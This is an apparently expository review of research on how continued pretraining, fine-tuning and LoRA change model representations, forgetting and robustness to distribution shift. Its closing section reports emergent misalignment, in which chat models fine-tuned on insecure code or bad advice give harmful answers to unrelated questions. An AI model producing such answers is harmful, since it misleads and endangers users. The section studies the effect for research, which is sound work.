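Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, continued the pretraining of encoders, the family of models that includes BERT. Their main starting model was ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder with 22 layers and about 150 million parameters, pretrained on general web text. They trained one copy on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text with masked prediction, and a second copy on the same text with next-token prediction, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier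 positions. They then trained both copies on a further 1 billion tokens with masked prediction, so both ended as ordinary encoders. The data, compute and learning-rate schedule were the same for both copies.

Touchent and de la Clergerie tested the models by fine-tuning each one on eight French biomedical tasks. The original encoder averaged 56.7 out of 100, the masked-only version 58.9 and the version with the next-token phase 61.6. Changing the objective therefore added more (2.8 points before rounding) than ordinary continued pretraining had (about 2.2). The gain from changing the objective was smaller in a 350-million-parameter French model (1.2 points) and in English (0.3 to 0.8 points).

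Compared layer by layer, the two trained models diverged by 56.5% overall, measured as 1 − CKA. Most of that divergence would have appeared without a change of objective, because two masked-only models that differed only in their random seed diverged by 49.7%. Those two models saw the same data in the same order, and the seed changed only which tokens were hidden and which activations were randomly switched off during training.

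The seed control is also a better baseline than pure noise, because it uses the same kind of model and the same texts.

Touchent and de la Clergerie therefore divided each layer's divergence between objectives by its divergence between seeds:

ratio = (1 − CKA(next-token phase, masked only)) / (1 − CKA(masked only, masked only with another seed))

A ratio of 1 means that the objective made no difference beyond chance, and the middle and later layers were close to 1. In layers 0 to 7, the ratios were between 5 and 44, and the reported overall effect was more than nine times seed noise. Ratios this high are possible partly because two seeds barely differ in the lowest layers, but the change itself is not tiny. If the overall figures are plain averages over 22 layers and the whole excess of 6.8 points is in the lowest eight, those layers diverged by about 19 points more than expected by chance.

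The lower layers had to change for the model to gain from the next-token phase. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during that phase, the average score fell to 59.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the masked-only model's. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead left it at 61.2, as did freezing the lowest layers only during the final masked phase. The latter result fits their finding that masked training did not undo the earlier change. The layers also seem to have adapted to one another, because copying the lowest eight from the model trained with the next-token phase into the masked-only model slightly lowered the score on the one task they tried.

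These experiments covered two forms of continued pretraining and did not compare either with fine-tuning. They also don't show that masked continued pretraining needs to change the lower layers, because the model whose lowest eight layers stayed frozen for 10 billion tokens did as well as the ordinary masked-only model.

Some training may reach lower layers because it gives the model a denser signal. Next-token prediction provides a target at every position, while the masked phase hid only 30% of tokens, and Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the deeper change to this difference. That would fit the finding that fine-tuning BERT on parsing changes it more deeply than fine-tuning it on natural language inference. However, their next-token phase changed both the density of the signal and whether the model could use later tokens, so the experiment can't show which mattered. If density is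 the cause, fine-tuning a next-token model on long written answers should change it about as deeply as training it on raw text.

Whether the text is new to the model may matter too. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the English gains were small because ModernBERT, their English starting point, had probably already seen biomedical papers in pretraining, so its lower layers had less left to learn. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the English runs also used a different data mixture.

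### A hundred million tokens or twenty billion

For next-token models, the most useful comparison is by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on instructions and, separately, on raw text, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA each time. The instruction sets had 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers and 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions. The raw text was up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or web pages about mathematics. They searched for a good learning rate for each method and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

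They measured learning with GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and its score is the share of generated programs that pass all the supplied checks. They measured forgetting by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where a lower average means the model has forgotten more. The table gives percentages. The LoRA results are for rank 256, except the general score after code instructions, which is for rank 64.

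| Training data | Target test, all weights | Target test, LoRA | General tests, all weights | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The target scores are the best that each method reached, and the general scores sometimes come from a different point in training. Training on instructions raised the target scores much more than training on raw text did, but this is weak evidence about how deeply each changes representations, because the instruction sets resemble the tests.

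The general scores suggest that the number of training tokens alone does not determine how much a model is disturbed. Full fine-tuning on code instructions left the model at 41.4, while continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of raw code left it at 54.5. Even 16 passes through the code instructions amounted to only about 1.2 billion tokens. Within each kind of training, models tended to forget more in longer runs. Content also mattered: the mathematical web pages, which are mostly ordinary English sentences, caused the least forgetting. However, forgetting is not a measure of internal change, and a model may do worse on multiple-choice questions partly because it has learned a new style of answering.

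The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is better evidence that long runs need a larger change. On raw code, LoRA at rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to reach about the score that full fine-tuning had at 4 billion. On raw mathematics, it never reached the score that full fine-tuning had at 4 billion. When trained on instructions, LoRA at the same rank matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. At least on this model, the limited change that LoRA allows was therefore enough for fine-tuning but not for continued pretraining.

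Thinking Machines attribute such gaps to the limited amount of information an adapter (the added LoRA weights) can store. They cite earlier research on artificial datasets in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimate that memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, a typical loss for a language model. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA at rank 256 has 0.7 billion parameters, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits. If the same figure roughly holds for Llama-2-7B, the 73 million tokens of code instructions would use about 5% of the adapter's capacity, while 20 billion tokens of raw code would need about 14 times that capacity. Biderman and colleagues saw the ranks separate clearly after about 1 billion tokens of raw code, the same order of magnitude as the estimated limit.

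This calculation is rough, because a model can learn from a dataset without memorising it. It also doesn't fit some of the instruction results. Rank 64 should have had room for the code instructions several times over, yet it reached only 41.7 on HumanEval after four passes, and rank 16 reached 35.8. Thinking Machines, by contrast, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets as long as the adapter had enough capacity. The disagreement may be partly due to different measurements. Thinking Machines measured loss, while Biderman and colleagues ran the generated programs, and a small difference in loss can decide whether a program works. Both groups agree that LoRA falls behind in training that resembles pretraining.

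The capacity argument applies whether or not the text is raw. If it is correct, fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of varied questions and answers would also require a larger change than LoRA at rank 256 could provide.

### The rank of the weight changes

Biderman and colleagues also looked at the weight changes themselves, and their result is easy to mistake for evidence that continued pretraining changes a model more deeply. Let Δ be a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before. The singular value decomposition writes Δ as a sum of simple pieces:

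Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors u and v have length 1. Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and moves the output along one direction, u. Its singular value σ is its size, and the largest piece comes first. The rank of Δ is the number of pieces with a non-zero σ, which LoRA limits to r. After full fine-tuning, nearly every σ is at least slightly above zero, so the rank is uninformative and researchers use other counts.

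Comparing "ranks" from different papers is risky because the papers may use different measures. Suppose Δ has four pieces, with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1. Its plain rank is 4. Biderman and colleagues count how many pieces are needed to reach 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. The squares here add up to 12 and the first three pieces contribute 11, or 92%, so this count is 3. Effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where each pᵢ is a singular value divided by the total of the singular values. Here the pᵢ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the effective rank is about 3.5. Stable rank is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square, which is 12/9, or about 1.3.

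Biderman and colleagues found that after just 0.25 billion tokens of raw code, the weight changes had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people usually choose for LoRA. The rank kept rising with more training. It was higher in the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each token separately, than in attention, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. Full fine-tuning evidently doesn't find the low-rank change that Hu and colleagues hypothesised, although Biderman and colleagues point out that one may still exist.

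This analysis covers only continued pretraining on code. According to the paper, full fine-tuning on instructions might produce changes of lower rank. So the factor of 10 to 100 compares continued pretraining with typical LoRA settings, not with fine-tuning.

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements. Sawada and Goyal trained all the weights in one group of feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The weight changes had an effective rank of 806 out of a possible 896 after training on Hausa instructions, and 839 after training on GSM8K. The model is much smaller than Llama-2-7B and the measure is different, so these figures can't show which kind of training produces the higher rank. But small fine-tuning sets can evidently produce weight changes of nearly full rank too.

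A high rank may not mean that a model has learned much, because random noise also has a high rank. Biderman and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produced singular values much like those they saw after full fine-tuning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) therefore recommends always comparing a weight change with noise, but reports a case in which even that comparison made two unrelated models look like a model before and after fine-tuning. On a rescaled measure of stable rank, the difference between the unrelated models scored 0.077, almost the same as a real fine-tuning update (0.080) and well below noise (0.336).

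*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It finds that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly relative to their original size and leaves the main directions of each weight matrix almost where they were. It concludes that fine-tuning stays within a low-dimensional space formed in pretraining. The stable main directions are weak evidence for this, because a small change of any rank barely moves a matrix's largest singular values. Biderman and colleagues also found the overall set of singular values almost unchanged after continued pretraining, although the change in the weights had a high rank. Both kinds of training can therefore keep the main structure of the weights intact while making small adjustments in many directions.

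None of these counts measures depth, meaning which layers' representations change. Rank is the number of directions a change has within one matrix, and a high-rank change can be too small to matter.

### Updating fewer weights

People usually continue pretraining with all the weights and often fine-tune with LoRA, so a comparison of two published models may reflect the difference between full training and LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the task the same and varies only the technique. It studies the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues trained, and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on six classification tasks. It finds that LoRA makes a different kind of change from full fine-tuning, not just a smaller one.

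Their method compares the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training:

1. Decompose the original and the trained matrix into their singular vectors.
2. Take the trained matrix's ten vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Find each one's highest cosine similarity with any original vector.
4. If that similarity is below a chosen threshold, count the vector as an "intruder dimension".

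Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions (large new directions), even at strict thresholds, because it made small adjustments to existing directions. LoRA produced them at all the usual ranks, but they disappeared at very high rank, for example in a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by shrinking them after training. In a model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the largest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by a third. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come from making the weights smaller in general. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation they also found in RoBERTa, which was 0.97 between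 the number of intruder dimensions and the loss on pretraining text.

LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their single-task comparisons, including ones where both did equally well on the task. The result reversed at high learning rates, and also when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before the next task. In that sequence, LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones, and the lowest ranks did worst. Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024) used a similar set-up with image models in *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* and found that lower ranks forgot less in vision transformers. The two groups used different kinds of data, and Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, so it is hard to tell which difference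 explains the conflicting results.

Sawada and Goyal dispute the importance of intruder dimensions. They weighted every direction in the trained matrices by its singular value and measured the share of the total weight in directions with no close match in the original matrix. It was 94% after full training of the chosen matrices and 96% after LoRA. Only methods that learned the new material poorly avoided such directions. If nearly all successful training produces them, they can't by themselves explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning forget differently.

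Sawada and Goyal propose that LoRA's problem is unused capacity. With a permitted rank of 896, ordinary LoRA had an effective rank of only 361, so most of the change was concentrated in relatively few directions. They added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the change more evenly across directions. In one setting, this raised the effective rank to 888 and improved both learning and retention. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, fell from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training mixture and from 19.6 to about 14.7 on Wikipedia text. The share of unmatched directions rose slightly to 97%, even though the model forgot much less.

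The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shuttleworth and colleagues mainly examined the ten directions with the largest singular values in each matrix, while Sawada and Goyal included thousands with small ones. A slight change in the weights can rotate these small directions a long way. Unmatched directions could be normal in general but harmful when a few are very large. Spreading the change evenly would then help by shrinking the largest ones. Consistent with this, Sawada and Goyal got much of the same benefit from a version of LoRA that only limits the largest singular value. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of a higher effective rank from that of a smaller norm.

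Researchers also disagree about how to set the scaling constant α. Biderman and colleagues recommend twice the rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend the same, and found that a fixed α of 8 led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting at every rank, with equal task accuracy. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for all ranks and couldn't improve on it, but judged settings by how well the model learned the new data. A setting that causes extra forgetting could still look good on that measure.

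The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how deeply training changes a model. LoRA trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but it can add large new directions where full fine-tuning preserves the old ones.

### The same text as prose or as questions

An experiment could settle whether raw text itself causes a deeper change by training one copy of a model on a set of documents as written and another on questions and answers about them, keeping everything else equal, and measuring the representations of both. No published experiment appears to do all of this, though several do part of it.

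In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters on the raw text of each of 40 documents (stories or patient records) and on questions and answers that the model had generated from it. They then asked the model about each document without showing it the text. The adapters trained on questions and answers scored 0.19 to 0.26 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapters trained on raw text scored hardly better than the unadapted model.

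The format of the training data can therefore greatly affect what a model can produce. But the better training set had an advantage because it used the same question format as the test. It probably also provided more training. Zuo and colleagues requested four question–answer pairs for every 64-word passage, so with the same batch size and number of passes over the data, the question format would give about four times as many training steps. They also used rank-16 LoRA on instruction-tuned models and measured answers, not representations. Training an adapter on raw text might have changed the model's representations just as much without enabling it to answer questions about the facts.

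*Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) tests a staged method that trains a model on documents first and then teaches it to answer questions. To match the number of tokens in the first two stages, a comparison model trained only on the questions, repeated 11 to 21 times. On one collection of documents, this repetition raised accuracy by 4.4 to 4.9 points over a short run on the questions. On the other, it made almost no difference to one model and lowered the accuracy of another by 2.9 points. The staged method was more accurate in three of the four settings and kept more general ability in all four, so the extra tokens explain only part of the benefit of training on documents. However, the staged method also includes a final step to restore general ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raw text.

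*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) has a design that others could adapt for larger runs. It trains Qwen2.5-7B on 50 billion tokens in each condition, with identical settings, and compares the plain text of scientific papers with the same papers rewritten as step-by-step exchanges. Both conditions are continued pretraining, and both mix in 20 billion tokens of general web text. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* comes closer to comparing fine-tuning with continued pretraining on an equal budget. It trains two small models in four ways, including on instructions and on program code, with equal token counts and the same optimiser settings. But instructions and code differ in subject as well as format, each run has under 6 million tokens, and the rank of a weight change doesn't show which layers' representations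 changed.

Equal token counts would not make the test fair. A million tokens of questions and answers may provide far fewer training targets than a million tokens of prose, since the questions usually don't count toward the loss. Matching the number of targets would require more question-and-answer text, and so more computation. The questions may also leave out most of a document or repeat one fact many times. An experimenter has to decide which of these quantities to keep equal, and the result could depend on that choice.

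The learning rate also matters, because a long run at a low rate might change a model less than a short run at a high one. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* uses a learning rate of 0.00002 to limit how much the model changes, while Touchent and de la Clergerie used a rate ten times higher on their much smaller encoders.

Existing results from separate papers don't allow a fair comparison between continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Both versions of continued pretraining by Touchent and de la Clergerie heavily changed the middle and later layers, whereas Zhao, Gong and colleagues found that fine-tuning left most layers of a 32-billion-parameter model almost unchanged. The first result comes from small encoders trained on billions of tokens and the second from a next-token model about 200 times larger, and the two studies measured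 changes on different texts. Two runs of the same continued pretraining can also diverge by 49.7%, so attributing the difference to raw text would require a fair comparison with at least two seeds for each kind of training.

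## Does a deeper change help on text unlike the training data?

Changing more of a model does not reliably help it on unfamiliar inputs, and in image models it often hurts. Most of the evidence comes from comparing full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which trains only a new output layer. If deeper changes were generally useful, full fine-tuning should do better than the probe on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

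Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, tested this on ten shifted image datasets. For one of them, DomainNet, they trained models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. Across the datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and the probe 82.9% on new images from the training distribution, but on the shifted images full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%.

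The probe's lead was 24 points on DomainNet, about 18 on two other datasets, and between 2 and 6 on five more. Full fine-tuning did better on the remaining two, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers designed each to closely replicate an existing dataset. So the probe has an advantage only when the shift is large.

The probe's advantage also depends on good pretrained features. In one test, the training photographs of animals included black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted photographs included brown bears and polar bears. With a strong pretrained model, the probe led by 82% to 78% on the shifted photographs. With a weaker one, full fine-tuning led by 71% to 66%, probably because a model with poor features has more to gain from changing them.

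Kumar and colleagues got the best averages by training the probe first, then fine-tuning all the weights starting from the probe's output layer. This scored 85.7% on the training distribution and 68.9% on the shifted images, so changing every weight did no harm on average if the output layer was already good.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the harm with a simple linear model. With a single feature, the model predicts v(b·x), where x is the input, the vector b turns it into a feature, and the number v is the output layer. For a training example with correct answer y and squared loss L, the gradient with respect to b is

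∂L/∂b = 2v(v(b·x) − y)x

This is always a multiple of x, so training changes b only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The feature therefore stays the same for any input perpendicular to all the training inputs. But v multiplies the feature for every input, so changing v affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

Suppose the true output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found exactly the right feature, b = (1, 1). The new output layer starts at v = 0.5, and the only training example is x = (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. With very small training steps, the weights follow

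dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁

db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v

db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate. This means v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.75v² − 1 = 0. The solution is v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20.

The model is right on its training example, but on x = (0, 1) it predicts vb₂ = 0.83 instead of 1. Fine-tuning fixed part of the error by changing b₁, so v never rose to 1, the value that gives the right answer with b₂ unchanged. A linear probe can't change b, so it raises v to 1, which makes the model right on every input. If full fine-tuning then starts from the probe's solution, the error is zero and the weights don't change.

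Stopping the training early wouldn't help in this example, since v rises steadily toward 1, from 0.5 to 0.83. On their image datasets, Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test images themselves, and full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe. A better starting point does help. If v starts at 0.9 in the example, it ends at about 0.95, and if it starts at 0, it ends at 0.79.

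The probe does better here only because the pretrained feature is perfect. If pretraining had given x₂ too much weight, with b = (1, 1.3), the probe would predict 1.3 on x = (0, 1), while full fine-tuning would predict 0.83 × 1.3 ≈ 1.08, which is closer to the correct value by luck. If the training data also included x = (0, 1), full fine-tuning could correct the feature and fit both examples, but the probe could not. This is why full fine-tuning usually does better on the training distribution.

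### Do the image results carry over to text?

In the linear model, fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar ones. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT represents out-of-domain text much as it did before. This looks like the same effect, but it doesn't show that the model's answers on that text got worse. Real networks also aren't linear, so training on one kind of input can change the features of almost any other.

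On the animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images too, by 0.0167 on average, compared with 0.0188 for familiar images. The features of shifted images moved less, as the theory predicts, but the difference is only 11%, and it isn't clear that this could explain the loss of accuracy.

Tomihari and Sato ran a similar test on text in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024). They trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews, then tested it on three datasets not used in training: Dynasent (sentences collected to challenge sentiment models), SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews). The table shows mean accuracy (%) over five runs and how far training moved the features of the Amazon reviews.

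| Method | Feature movement | Amazon | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 2.3 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 2.2 | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Full fine-tuning beat the probe on all three unseen datasets, the reverse of the main image result. RoBERTa's frozen features may not be good enough for this task, since the probe was also almost 6 points behind on the Amazon reviews. If so, the result is consistent with the image experiment that used the weaker pretrained model.

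Tomihari and Sato conclude that training the probe first makes the model more robust than full fine-tuning alone, but the evidence is thin. The advantage averages 0.7 points over the unseen datasets, while the standard deviation between runs is about 1 to 3 points. Their results are more informative about whether depth matters. Full fine-tuning moved the features more than eight times as far as the two-step method, yet the two were about equally accurate on unseen text. LoRA moved the features an intermediate distance and had the best average accuracy on the unseen datasets. Training a probe before LoRA moved them least of all the methods that changed them, and its average accuracy was lower than full fine-tuning's.

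Full fine-tuning also changed the features of the unseen texts, moving them 87% to 95% as far as those of the Amazon reviews. Merchant and colleagues found a much larger difference between the fine-tuning data and other text, perhaps because their other text was Wikipedia sentences, whereas all four datasets here consist of text that expresses opinions.

Tomihari and Sato give another reason why the two-step method moves the features so little. Training the probe on the Amazon reviews increased the norm of the output layer from about 1 to about 120, and with output weights that large, a small movement of the features is enough to change the prediction. The lower learning rate, a tenth of the rate for ordinary full fine-tuning, must have contributed too.

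In a smaller experiment, a linear probe scored higher than full fine-tuning, but only the probe was trained on tweets from the target distribution. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, used GPT-2 to classify tweets as positive or negative. They trained the probe on 300 hand-labelled tweets and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 others whose labels came from emoticons. On hand-labelled tweets, the probe scored 86.3% and the fine-tuned model 84.1%. For a fairer comparison, they also trained a new probe on the fine-tuned model, again with 300 hand-labelled tweets, and it scored 84.7%. Given the uncertainty of more than a point, the difference between the two probes is too small to show that fine-tuning damaged the features.

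Freezing the representations doesn't make a model robust either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on frozen language-model activations perform worse when the inputs become long or change to multi-turn conversations.

There is therefore little evidence in text so far for the image result that a probe beats full fine-tuning on large shifts. Fine-tuning may also distort features less in current language models. In the linear model, the distortion comes from training the features together with a new, poorly initialized output layer. A next-token model fine-tuned on written answers keeps its pretrained prediction layer, so it starts closer to the two-step method. This is an extrapolation from a linear model, and a pretrained prediction layer can still suit a new task badly.

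### Less change, or a better change?

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) examined whether limiting the change to a model makes it generalise better. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The pretraining data described the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

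Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Models whose weights changed less in fine-tuning tended to do better, with a correlation of −0.40 between weight change and accuracy. This correlation alone does not show that smaller changes cause better generalisation.

Yang and Park tested this by penalising changes to the representations during fine-tuning. Models with good representations still learned the task and generalised, but models with poor ones did badly even on the kind of example they were trained on. So a small change was mostly a sign that the model already represented the cities well, and forcing the change to be small did not help models that represented them poorly.

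A large change in the right direction did help. Yang and Park trained two poor models on ordinary pretraining text while pulling their representations toward those of a good model, and continued to do so during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to 27% and 28%. When they instead trained the poor models to copy the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7%.

They repeated part of this with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers have published runs with different seeds. The models learned facts about invented people, cities and countries, then answered questions that required combining two facts they had only seen separately. The weakest 160-million-parameter model answered 22% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. Holding its representations near their starting point raised this to between 24% and 29%, depending on the layer. Pulling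 the representations at layer 10 of 12 toward a stronger model's raised it to 40%, but doing this at layer 2 was no better than holding them near their starting point.

In the 410-million-parameter version, pulling deep layers toward a stronger model raised one weak model's score from 28% to between 47% and 56%. Limiting how much the representations changed also helped that model, but it helped another weak model at only one of the three layers tested. These gains were small and unreliable. Redirecting the change toward a stronger model gave larger gains, but it requires having a stronger model to copy.

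Continued pretraining might also redirect the change, but one result from Yang and Park is discouraging. They pretrained some models without any statement relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Further training on the original tasks, with the missing statements added, did not merge the maps. None of 25 runs then generalised better than the poor models. This further training resembles continued pretraining more than ordinary fine-tuning because it used the pretraining tasks. The models had only six layers and the data were artificial, so the result may not hold for large models, but it shows that adding missing data later doesn't always make up for its absence at the start.

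### Which layers should change?

The best place for a change may depend on the shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, studied image models that received a small labelled sample from the new distribution. They trained one block of layers at a time, froze the others, and compared the results with full fine-tuning:

- For corrupted images, the first block was best, and beat full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average.
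- For new subtypes of familiar categories, such as vegetables missing from the original training set, a middle block was best.
- For changes in how features relate to labels, such as a different link between gender and hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the last layer was best.

Training the wrong layers can remove most of the benefit. In one dataset of medical images, lighting differs between hospitals. Without adaptation, the model scored 86.2% on images from the new hospital. Full fine-tuning raised this to 92.3% and training only the embedding layer to 95.6%, but training only the last three layers raised it to just 87.5%. The order was reversed on satellite images from new regions, where the original model scored 35.5%. Training the last three layers raised this to 44.9%, full fine-tuning to 38.9% and training the embedding layer to just 36.0%.

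Lee and colleagues found these advantages by trying every block, so a user who has to guess which one to tune would gain less. On the corrupted images, the advantage also shrank as the labelled sample grew. The test images came from the same source as the labelled sample, so the experiments measure performance in the target domain, not on an unseen distribution. They do show that full fine-tuning can change layers that are better left alone. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from airflow simulation, where a small adapter on frozen features kept 83% of full fine-tuning's gain on new wing shapes.

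By analogy, a language model might need changes to its lower layers to process hospital abbreviations, but only to its top layers to use a new set of labels. The evidence for this in text is mixed. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's experiments, changes to the lowest layers mattered for next-token training but not for masked training.

### Shifts that pretraining cannot repair

Some failures come from what the fine-tuning data teach, and better representations do little to prevent them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a classifier with one layer of weights. If w₀ is the vector of pretrained weights, then training with a suitable learning rate ends at

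w = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to all training inputs)

where w* depends only on the training data. If the training inputs vary only in x₁, the data determine the weight on x₁ whatever its starting value, and the weight on x₂ stays as pretraining left it. Pretraining can therefore help with inputs that contain something new, but not with inputs like those in the training data. Unlike the model of Kumar and colleagues, this one has no separate output layer that rescales everything, so fine-tuning can't spoil what pretraining learned about x₂.

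To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained image models with 78 trained from scratch, after training all of them on ImageNet. Accuracy on a shifted dataset usually rises with accuracy on the original one, so they measured how much more accurate each pretrained model was than the models trained from scratch would predict. Some pretrained models had a substantial advantage on sketches. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles the training images, the largest advantage was 1.8 points. One of the models had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images, so more pretraining of the same kind seems unlikely to close the gap.

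In experiments with constructed shifts of known types, pretraining helped when the new images were upside down or had an unfamiliar tint. It gave almost no advantage when a tint predicted the label in the fine-tuning images but not in the test images, because any reliance on the tint was a shortcut learned during fine-tuning.

The rule may be less strict for language models. In the counting experiments by Jain and colleagues, pretraining affected whether a model learned the shortcut or the real skill from the same fine-tuning data.

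When biased data are the problem, changing the data can work better than changing more of the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognise hair colour with only 64 examples, chosen to remove the bias. That model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. Similarly, a sentiment model that has learned to treat every horror film as bad needs positive reviews of horror films. Continued pretraining on unlabelled reviews would teach it more about how people write about films, but might not correct the mistaken link between genre and label.

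### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change behaviour far outside that data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later studies produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

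The effect is broad but not uniform. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether the original model's representations could predict which questions would get harmful answers. For 12 combinations of model and training set, their method was:

1. Compute the original model's representation of every training prompt, and average them.
2. Measure how far the representation of each of 822 test prompts is from that average.
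3. Fine-tune the model, and have another model score its answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.
4. Group the test prompts by distance, and compare the average score of each group with its distance.

After fine-tuning, groups of prompts further from the training data got less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because averaging over up to 20 prompts removes much of the noise, and because Li, Dai and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation. For three of the four training sets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may itself make harmful answers more likely. For the fourth, insecure code, the nearer prompts were not more open-ended, and harmfulness still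 correlated with distance.

The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average across their models and datasets.

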